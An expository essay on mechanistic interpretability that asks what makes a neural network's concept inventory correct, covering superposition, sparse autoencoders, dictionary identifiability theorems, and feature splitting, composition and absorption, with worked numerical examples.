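# What counts as a correct concept inventory for a neural network

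## Features, dictionaries and what "correct" could mean

A concept inventory is a list of the properties that a neural network represents. For a language model it might include "this text is in Arabic", "this noun is plural" and "this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge". Engineers choose how a network learns, but training doesn't label the variables the network ends up using, so researchers have to identify them afterwards. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Since 2023 the field's main tool for identifying these variables has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. But SAEs trained on the same network with different settings, or just a different random starting point, produce different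 dictionaries. One of them may be closer than the rest to what the network represents, or there may be no single correct list.

### Neurons and superposition

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer it produces a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each piece of input (in a language model, a word or part of a word). In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the simplest inventory is a list of neurons with a meaning for each.

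This works for some neurons, such as those in vision models that fire for curves and little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In the small language model studied in the paper, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

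The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. They varied how often each feature was absent. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

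The pentagon represents five features as directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is direction 1. To read off any feature, we take the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The result is about 0.31 for feature 1's two neighbours, −0.81 for the other two and 1 for feature 1 itself. Subtracting 0.31 from every result and turning negative numbers into zero (the operation called ReLU) leaves only feature 1, at a reduced strength.

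When features 1 and 3 are present together, their directions lie 144 degrees apart and their sum points exactly along direction 2, with length 0.62. The activation is therefore identical to that of feature 2 at strength 0.62, and choosing between the two interpretations requires an assumption about how often features occur together. If features are sparse, meaning that few are active for any one input, such collisions are rare, which is why superposition is useful only for sparse features.

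Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng bound how many features a layer can store in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If at most k of m features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and read each one off with a linear operation. With k fixed, going from a million features to a billion raises that number by only half.

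None of this shows that superposition occurs in large language models. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case of one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

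### The linear representation hypothesis

The pentagon takes for granted that a feature is a direction. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form, an activation is approximately a weighted sum

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is the fixed direction of one feature and each a is the strength of that feature for the input in hand. The best-known evidence is old by the standards of the field: in networks that turn words into vectors, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

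Lewis Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates a weak form of the hypothesis, on which some or many features are directions, from a strong form, on which all or nearly all of them are. The weak form has plenty of support. Researchers regularly find directions that track a concept, and adding such a direction to an activation often changes the model's output in the expected way. However many such successes there are, they don't establish the strong form, and there is evidence against it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define features that cannot be broken into separate one-dimensional parts and ask whether language models contain them. Garg and colleagues also distinguish storing features linearly from being able to read them linearly. Linear storage with a non-linear reader needs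 only about k log(m/k) neurons, so requiring a linear reader places an extra demand on the network.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it would count "cat plus car" as a feature. A network that predicts protein structure may use chemical regularities nobody has noticed, so "any property a human can understand" is too narrow. They worked with a third definition, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. More than two years later, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions were still elusive. They call an entry in an SAE's dictionary a "latent". Keeping this term separate from "feature" is useful because a latent is something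 a researcher has produced, and it is disputed whether it is also a feature of the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes how strongly each latent should fire, and the decoder adds up the directions of the latents that did:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f is a list of m numbers, one per latent, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and the columns of D are the dictionary. Usually m is much larger than the number of dimensions in x. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

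loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Researchers usually fix every column of D at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the values of f and lengthen the columns to compensate, lowering the penalty without making f sparser. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values of f.

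Suppose an SAE has three latents for two-dimensional activations. The dictionary directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder rows are (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the offsets b are 0, 0 and −0.2, and c is zero. For the activation (3, 4), latent 1 computes 3 − 8 = −5 and latent 2 computes −6 + 4 = −2, and ReLU turns both into 0. Latent 3 computes 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.2 = 4.8, so it fires. The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), which is close to the original, with a squared error of 0.04. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 1.92 and the total loss is 1.96.

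Latent 1 at strength 3 and latent 2 at strength 4 would also describe the same activation, and would rebuild it perfectly. But the penalty would then be 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so training favours the slightly inaccurate description with a single latent. If the researcher had allowed only two latents, and those had settled on the axes, the strengths would have been 3 and 4. The loss does not measure which description matches the variables that later layers use. Bricken and colleagues point out that their SAE does not use a latent's effects on the model's output, so those effects can serve as a check afterwards.

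The procedure is the same at full scale. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a latent fires and labels its meaning.

### Matching the entries of two dictionaries

Comparing two inventories requires some way to decide when an entry in one is the same as an entry in the other. Labels are too loose for this, so researchers compare directions. The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

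cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. To compare two dictionaries, researchers find the most similar latent in the second for each latent in the first, and count a match if the similarity passes a threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual threshold of 0.7 for SAEs trained on the small language model GPT-2. For a set of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2, it uses 0.4, a value chosen after exploratory analysis.

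In the small example above, suppose a second dictionary holds only the two axes. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has similarity 0.6 with the first axis and 0.8 with the second. At a threshold of 0.7, it counts as "the same latent" as (0, 1), although the two directions are 37 degrees apart and the latent has a large component that (0, 1) lacks. At a threshold of 0.4, it matches both axes. In a real network, a similarity of 0.7 is still far more than coincidence, since two random directions in the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 Small activation typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, but it doesn't show that two latents are identical. The measure also ignores the encoder, so two latents can match in direction and yet fire on different texts.

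### Three standards of correctness

An inventory can be correct in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

Under the reconstruction standard, an inventory is correct if the network's activations can be rebuilt from it. Researchers measure the squared error, or they put the rebuilt activations back into the network and measure how much worse it performs. Current dictionaries do only moderately well. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, and its language modelling fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an inventory is correct, because a dictionary with one latent for every activation in the data would achieve it without explaining anything.

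On the computational standard, a correct inventory names the variables the network computes with. Reconstruction error cannot identify these variables, as the activation (3, 4) showed, so the test is to strengthen or suppress a latent and see whether the network behaves as the label predicts. Barez and colleagues define a feature as both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. A variable can pass the intervention test even if people find it hard to name. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which has a clear job in a program but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output.

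The practical standard is whether the inventory serves some human purpose, such as monitoring a model for a particular kind of behaviour, so whether an inventory is correct depends on what the user needs it for. Sharkey and colleagues describe SAEs trained on ordinary text that had no good latent for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts did have one. Someone studying refusals would call the ordinary-text inventory defective, but someone studying grammar might never notice the missing latent.

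### The hope of a complete list

These standards specify what an inventory has to fit, but not how many inventories can fit it. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no variant list would do as well), complete (nothing the network represents is missing) and atomic (no entry breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers first hoped that neurons would be such units, until they found polysemantic neurons. They then turned to SAEs, conjecturing that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's "true features".

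Much of the reason for wanting a canonical list comes from AI safety. No finite set of behavioural tests can show that a model will never deceive people. Elhage and colleagues thought that being able to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model might offer a way round this. With a full list, one could make statements about everything the model represents, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. They had in mind something like the claim that no deception feature takes part in certain specified computations. The list would still contain deception features, since a model that understands the world has to represent deception somehow. Smith finds the same strategy in Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note on the field's long-term goals.

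This strategy depends heavily on canonicity. If the list is incomplete, the absence of an entry proves nothing. If several lists are equally good, "no deception feature takes part in this computation" might be true for one and false for another.

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, named the assumption behind the strategy the strong feature hypothesis in order to argue against it. The hypothesis combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction stands for one thing a person can understand in isolation. Together they imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. The two parts are independent, since a network could compute entirely with directions, many of them meaningless to us, or have intelligible features that aren't directions. Smith suspects that many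 researchers rely on the whole hypothesis in their methods but would not defend it if someone spelled it out.

### Discovery or choice

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not commit to either view, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models supported the first.

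The case for discovery starts from the fact that a trained network gets from input to output through some intermediate variables and not others, just as a compiled program does after its source code is lost. The toy models have a known right answer, because the experimenters supplied the features and could see where the network put them. On this view, the disagreement between dictionaries is measurement error. SAEs are crude instruments with some false assumptions built in, and better instruments should produce lists that converge. This view doesn't require the strong feature hypothesis. There could be a single true inventory even if it included curved shapes as well as directions, and entries no human would recognise.

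The case for treating a feature inventory as a choice is that training determines the weights, and the weights determine the activations, but neither comes divided into features. To divide them, a researcher has to choose things such as a dictionary size, a penalty for using many latents at once, and a threshold for calling two latents the same. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. Toy models don't refute the case for choice, because the experimenter decides their features before training. One inventory can still be plainly better than another once someone has fixed a purpose and a tolerance for error, and an entry that lumps cat faces with car fronts is bad for almost any purpose. Defenders of choice deny only that, once the purpose and tolerance are fixed, there is some further fact about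 which features the network really has.

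## When mathematics guarantees a single dictionary

A dictionary could be correct simply because no other dictionary can represent the same data as well. Whether this ever happens is a mathematical question that signal processing researchers were studying well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

Accurate reconstruction alone does not single out a dictionary. Leave out the offset c from the SAE's formula, so that an activation is x = Df, where D holds the dictionary directions and f their strengths. Now take any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect a second matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Then

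Df = (DR)(R⁻¹f)

The dictionary DR, with strengths R⁻¹f, rebuilds every activation exactly as well as D does. Different choices of R give infinitely many different lists of directions.

Sparsity can single out one dictionary among several that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose the dictionary consists of the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and R is a rotation by 45 degrees, which turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 0) is 2 times the first axis. It is also 1.41 times the first rotated direction minus 1.41 times the second. Both descriptions are exact, but the first uses one entry, of size 2, while the second uses two entries whose absolute values sum to 2.83. If the two features never occur together, every activation lies on one of the axes, and the axes are the only pair of directions that can describe each activation with a single entry.

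Whether sparsity favors one dictionary depends on how the data are spread. If the activations form a round cloud, the average total strength is the same for every rotation, so no pair of directions is better than another. If the two features always occur together at equal strength, every activation lies on the diagonal, and the rotated dictionary is sparser. Any guarantee therefore needs conditions on the data as well as on the directions.

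A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine everything about it except the order of its entries and the length of each direction. No condition can fix those two. We can always reorder the entries, or double the length of a direction and halve its strength, and neither change matters to an inventory.

### The classical conditions

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, considered data in which each activation combines at most k of m directions. They assumed that two different lists of strengths, each with at most k non-zero entries, never produce the same activation. Two such lists differ in at most 2k entries, so this assumption is equivalent to every set of 2k directions being linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others). Mathematicians call this the spark condition,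 because the spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, which must exceed 2k.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions meets the condition for k = 1, since no two of its directions lie on the same line. It fails for k = 2, because features 1 and 3 together can produce the same activation as feature 2 alone. Spreading the directions as far apart as possible doesn't guarantee that different inputs produce different activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that three directions spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero, so an input with all three features at equal strength produces the same activation as an input with none. At most n directions can be independent in n dimensions, so k can be at most n/2. For a layer with 768 dimensions, that limit is 384, which is loose if only a few dozen features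 are active at a time.

The data must also contain enough variety. Suppose k = 2. Every activation that combines features 1 and 2 lies in one plane, and every activation that combines features 1 and 3 lies in another. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of entries, so if the first plane contains enough varied activations, several of them must use the same pair. That pair must then span the plane. The same is true of the second plane. The two planes meet in a single line along the direction of feature 1, and Hillar and Sommer prove that the rival dictionary must have an entry along that line. Repeating the argument recovers every feature. Under these conditions, any method that rebuilds the data with m entries, at most k of them active at once, has found the original dictionary.

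One version of the theorem assumes k + 1 randomly drawn activations from every possible combination of k features. That is 30 activations for five features taken two at a time, but about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 features taken 40 at a time. These numbers are sufficient and may be far more than necessary, but no training set comes anywhere near 10⁹⁸ activations.

Garfinkle and Hillar relaxed several of the requirements in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016). Not every combination has to occur, as long as each feature belongs to a set of combinations that have only that feature in common, and every feature belongs to equally many combinations. For example, if nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid, the combinations can be the three rows and three columns. Each feature is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so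 six combinations are enough instead of 84 (though the proof needs more samples from each). The result also tolerates noise, since small errors in the activations lead to proportionally small errors in the recovered directions. The researcher doesn't have to know the exact number of features either. In the grid case, each surplus entry in the rival dictionary reduces the number of features the theorem guarantees by at most one.

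The dictionary's size still needs an upper limit, because a dictionary with one entry per activation always fits. Almost every dictionary with enough dimensions meets the spark condition, but it is hard to check whether a particular one does. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays practical as dictionaries grow. A network's directions come from training rather than a random draw, so the result for "almost every" dictionary is encouraging but doesn't prove that a particular network's dictionary meets the condition.

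### Rivals of other sizes

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how many are active on a given word. Theorems that compare only dictionaries of about the same size and sparsity therefore leave out many relevant alternatives. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let both numbers vary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026).

They begin by postulating their formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. Under this postulate, there is a dictionary D of M unit-length directions, and every input has a list f of non-negative strengths, at most K of them above zero, such that the activation is exactly Df. They call the directions in D atomic features.

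The directions must satisfy a stronger form of the spark condition, the lower restricted isometry property. For some fixed γ between 0 and 1, and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

The spark condition requires only that different descriptions give different activations, while this one requires the distance between the activations to be at least γ times the distance between the descriptions. Suppose the directions are (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and one input has only the first feature and another has only the second, both at strength 1. Their descriptions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 1.41 apart, but their activations are only 0.63 apart, so γ can be no larger than 0.45. The more the directions overlap, the smaller γ becomes.

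Any competing dictionary must meet the same condition at its own level of sparsity, which excludes some that a researcher might obtain. For example, a dictionary with directions for "tree", "sidewalk" and "tree beside sidewalk" fails the condition if two or more entries can be active at once, because the third direction is a sum of the other two.

The data must satisfy a condition called K-richness. For any K features, the combinations of strengths they take on inputs where no other feature is active must not all fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. For two features, the pairs of strengths can't all fall on finitely many lines through the origin. If one feature always appeared at exactly twice the strength of the other, all the pairs would lie on one line, and the condition would fail.

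Finally, Peng and colleagues define which rivals count. A dictionary with m entries, at most k of them active for any input, is "efficient" if any one of these holds:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K, whatever the size
- m < M and k < 2K

By Theorem 1, every efficient dictionary that rebuilds all the activations exactly is the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. Suppose a network has a million atomic features and uses at most 50 at once. Then every exact dictionary, whatever its size, must use at least 50 entries for some input. The only exact dictionary with a million entries and at most 50 active at once is the atomic dictionary. An exact dictionary with 999,999 entries must use at least 100 of them for some input.

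The last claim is the surprising one, and its proof starts from the same geometry as the classical theorems. Because of richness, the space spanned by any K atomic features must fit inside the space spanned by some k entries of the rival, so k can't be less than K. Peng and colleagues then link each atomic feature to the rival entries needed to rebuild it. If k is less than 2K, any group of up to K atomic features is linked to at most 2K − 1 entries. Because the features are independent, any group of up to 2K of them is also linked to at least as many entries as it has members. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts about small groups imply that a group of any size is linked to at least as many entries as it has members. By Hall's theorem, a standard result on matching, each atomic feature can then be matched to a different rival entry. The rival therefore has at least M entries,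 and a smaller one can't exist unless k is at least 2K.

A dictionary that is smaller by a wide margin can cost far more than this. For almost every choice of directions, a further theorem gives the lower bound

k ≥ 1 + (n − 1)(M − m)/M

where n is the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions and 100,000 atomic features, dropping a tenth of the entries means that some input needs at least 309 active at once. If only a few entries are dropped, this bound falls below 2K, and Theorem 1 is the stronger result.

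Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with vocabulary. Someone who looks out each day at a tree by a sidewalk, and who can use very few words, might invent "sidewalktree". This saves a word each day, but only while the scene stays the same. A tree standing alone has to be called a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which takes two words where "tree" takes one. In vectors, with t for the tree and s for the sidewalk, the speaker is writing t as (t + s) + (−s).

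Suppose, though, that sidewalks never appeared without trees, and that each object always came at the same strength. The words "tree" and "sidewalktree" would then describe every scene in a single word, using fewer words overall than the natural pair, "tree" and "sidewalk". The richness condition rules this out, but it is demanding for real text because every combination of K features must occur with nothing else active, however odd the combination. Taken strictly, it also requires infinitely many inputs whenever K is 2 or more, because a finite set of strengths always fits on finitely many lines. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many inputs, so the theorem describes an idealised network.

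Hierarchies violate richness in a more ordinary way. Every labrador is a dog, so combinations that include "labrador" but not "dog" never occur. Peng and colleagues show that this can leave the directions undetermined even when the list of concepts is fixed. Suppose "dog" is the direction (1, 0) and "labrador" is (0, 1). An input with dog at strength 2 and labrador at strength 1 then gives the activation (2, 1). A second dictionary keeps the same direction for "dog" but uses (−2, 1) for "labrador", and it rebuilds the same activation with dog at strength 4 and labrador at strength 1. The two dictionaries are equally sparse, and their entries fire on exactly the same inputs. Yet the cosine similarity between the two labrador directions is only 0.45, so they would count as different latents under the usual threshold of 0.7.

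Peng and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. We don't yet know whether real networks meet the assumptions. They also derive testable predictions about SAEs of different sizes.

### Why a trained autoencoder can miss the guarantee

Even if a network had an atomic dictionary, an SAE might not find it, because that dictionary might not have the lowest loss. The theorems concern exact descriptions with a strict limit on the number of active entries. An SAE's reconstructions are approximate, and many versions penalise the total strength of the latents instead of the number active.

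*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any dictionary must meet if it minimises a loss of this sort. Under these conditions, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while another latent is firing. For example, suppose the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular and an input has both at strength 1. A single "labrador-and-dog" direction halfway between them reconstructs the activation with a lower total strength, just as one latent did for the activation (3, 4). The same is true for every labrador, so the best possible SAE would merge the two directions even if the network kept the features separate. Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents, which suggests that real SAEs meet it.

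The same saving is possible for any features that occur together, if the dictionary has spare entries. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, one optimal solution gives each activation its own entry. This can't happen in Peng and colleagues' theorem, because its richness condition supplies infinitely many distinct activations and the dictionary is finite. Real training sets are finite, so a wide enough dictionary could have an entry for every activation.

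Training may also fail to find the best dictionary. The loss is non-convex in the directions and strengths together, so it can have many valleys of different depths, and the random starting point affects which one training reaches. Dorrell rewrote the problem in a form that becomes convex, so that every valley is equally deep, once the dictionary has N(N + 1)/2 entries for N activations. For the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, that would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ entries.

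*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) adds two obstacles that come from the design of the SAE. Most SAEs allow only positive strengths. If the network uses both ends of a direction, say for positive and negative sentiment, the SAE needs two latents that point in opposite directions. These directions add up to zero, so the dictionary's spark is 2 and the classical condition fails even for k = 1.

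The other obstacle is the encoder. Finding the sparsest description of an activation is a hard search problem even when the dictionary is known, and a standard SAE attempts it with one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of this on artificial data with a known dictionary. They trained pairs of SAEs from different random seeds, matched up their latents, and computed the overlap between the sets active on the same input (the number active in both, divided by the number active in either). For one SAE design, the overlap was 0.49. When they kept the learned dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower step-by-step search, the overlap rose to 0.91, so most of the disagreement came from the encoders rather than the learned directions.

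They also prove that this gap is unavoidable for some dictionaries. With such a dictionary, for any continuous encoder there is another encoder that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore have the same dictionary directions but identify different features in the same text.

### Repairing the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues tried to remove these obstacles one at a time. They allowed negative strengths, and they penalized overlap among directions likely to be active together, to encourage a version of the restricted isometry condition that covers only combinations occurring in the data. They also gave the encoder five steps of computation instead of one. They then proved that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and strengths if both reconstruct the activations accurately and meet this data-based condition,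 and if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations (for instance, no two features may always appear together). The difference between the SAEs goes to zero as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

The test on artificial data used sparse sums of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. The test on a real network used activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. For SAEs trained from different seeds, the table gives the average similarity between matched directions and the overlap between active latents. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

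| SAE design | Artificial data: similarity | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (keeps the k largest strengths) | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Penalty on overlapping directions | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the repairs worked almost perfectly. Even when Nelson and colleagues drew the true directions in clusters, which made them overlap more, the full design reached a similarity of 0.93 and an overlap of 0.87. On Pythia, allowing negative strengths helped, but the five-step encoder made the SAEs agree less than the standard design did, even though it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four. The same happened with DINOv2, a vision model.

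Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to optimisation rather than to a basic limit on what the encoder can express. They may be right, but the artificial data had a sparse dictionary because the experimenters built one in, and nobody knows whether Pythia's activations have one. If they don't, a better encoder could lower the error in many different ways, and there would be no single dictionary for the SAEs to converge on. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

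### Whether there is a sparse code to find

These theorems all assume that a network's activations have a sparse code of the right kind. If they do, any different dictionary must be larger or give a less sparse code. None of the theorems shows that a language model's activations have such a code. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result, and add that a conclusion this strong might even count as evidence against the postulate behind it. Training an SAE doesn't settle the matter either, since an SAE will also return a dictionary for a round cloud of activations, where any rotation of that dictionary would be just as good.

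One way to argue that the code exists is to show that training would produce it. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) consider a network that learns to classify inputs. They assume that hidden variables generate each input and that the probability of each label depends on certain weighted sums of those variables. They prove that if the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are independent sums, a network with the lowest possible loss must represent the sums linearly in the part of the layer that affects its output. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally non-linear. In a simulation with eight independent sums, non-linear encoders outperformed linear ones in layers of two, four and six dimensions but had no advantage at eight.

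There can be many more hidden variables than sums, as in superposition. If few variables are active at a time and the weights in the sums satisfy the spark condition, the layer also satisfies it, and the individual variables can be recovered in principle. In practice, when one variable was active at a time, the variables recovered by dictionary learning had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones, and this fell as more became active together. A sparse solver trained with access to the true variables recovered them almost perfectly in all these cases, so the layer had retained the information and the difficulty was in finding the dictionary without that access.

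This replaces an assumption about the network with one about the world. Zhou and Klindt assume that sparse variables underlie the data, and from this they derive a sparse code in the activations. Whether such variables exist is, in their words, "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". Because the true variables are unknown for trained networks, they could test only an indirect prediction, that neurons with clearer meanings have closer counterparts in other networks. They found that pattern in vision models and, more weakly, in language models.

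Disagreement between SAEs is just as hard to interpret. It would be evidence against a unique sparse code only if the SAEs came close to meeting the theorems' conditions, and the standard designs mostly don't. Some of the disagreement may come from the SAEs rather than the network, and experiments that vary one setting at a time could measure how much.

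## How the inventory changes with dictionary size

Dictionary size is the easiest of these settings to vary, and its effects appeared in the first large experiments. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same layer of a small language model. The smallest had one latent for base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols ("hello" becomes "aGVsbG8="), and it seemed to fire throughout every base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 latents and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

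One of the three latents fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. They predict almost the same continuations, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to another digit, probably because of how the model splits text into tokens, the pieces it reads one at a time. Two neighbouring digits would have formed a single token, so a single-digit token can't be followed by another digit. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on most strongly and found ordinary text characters inside. The top strings for the other two contained none. The model apparently distinguishes base64 that encodes text from base64 that encodes something else, which nobody had thought to look for.

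### Fine-grained features or composites

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain the "true features", and they expected many of these to lie in tight clusters with similar directions. If they are right, a small dictionary has to cover each cluster with one latent, so the single base64 latent is a summary and the finer latents are closer to the truth. The choice of dictionary size also wouldn't matter much, because every size would describe the same features at a different level of detail.

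The finer latents do predict different words. In the dictionary of 512, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". In the dictionary of 16,384, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup".

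But "the in algebra" could also be a composite. The network may represent "the" with one direction and "algebra" with another, and the SAE may merge them because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but still expected some of these latents to be real. A network with two separate features could only add their predictions together (words that follow "the", plus words common in algebra), while a dedicated feature could predict "quotient" more sharply. Such a feature would therefore be useful to the network, but this doesn't show that the network has one.

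Larger dictionaries get closer to the network's features if the finest latents are real, but move away from them if those latents are composites.

### Coloured shapes

Leask and colleagues explain composition with an example from Smith. A network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions of length 1, and each input is one coloured shape. If b is the direction for blue and s is the direction for square, the activation for a blue square is b + s.

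Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe all nine combinations. Two of them fire for each input, each at strength 1, so the total strength is 2. A dictionary of nine latents can instead have one for each combination. The blue-square direction is b + s divided by √2, which gives it length 1, and this latent rebuilds the activation by itself:

√2 × (b + s)/√2 = b + s

The total strength is now √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so an SAE with room for nine latents gets a lower loss from the composites, even though the network in the example has six features.

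Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, or 100 if each combination has a composite latent. Adding ten sizes raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000. A small dictionary can't hold that many composites, so they should become more common as dictionaries grow.

Comparing directions can hide the change, because the blue-square direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both b and s, just enough to count as a match for each.

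### How a general latent acquires exceptions

Colours and shapes can occur in any combination, but many concepts are nested. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that sparsity distorts an inventory in a less obvious way when one feature implies another.

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The activation for "short" is p + c. For other S-words it is p, if we ignore everything else about them. Now consider a dictionary of two latents with an adjustable number δ between 0 and 1:

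- Latent 1 has encoder row p − δc and direction p.
- Latent 2 has encoder row c and direction c + δp.

On an ordinary S-word, latent 1 fires at strength 1, latent 2 stays at zero, and the result is p. On "short", the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the decoder returns

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is exact for any δ, but the total strength on "short" is 2 − δ, so a penalty on total strength favours δ = 1. Then latent 1 fires on every S-word except "short", and latent 2's direction contains the information that "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

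The penalty falls even when it accounts for the length of latent 2's direction, which this algebra allows to exceed 1. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) accounts for length by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. The penalty on "short" is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1, the same reduction as for the blue square.

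Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the more general latent did not fire when the specific feature was present, as the algebra predicts. When the specific feature came with the general one 95% of the time instead of always, the general latent still fired for the pair, but at about two thirds of its usual strength.

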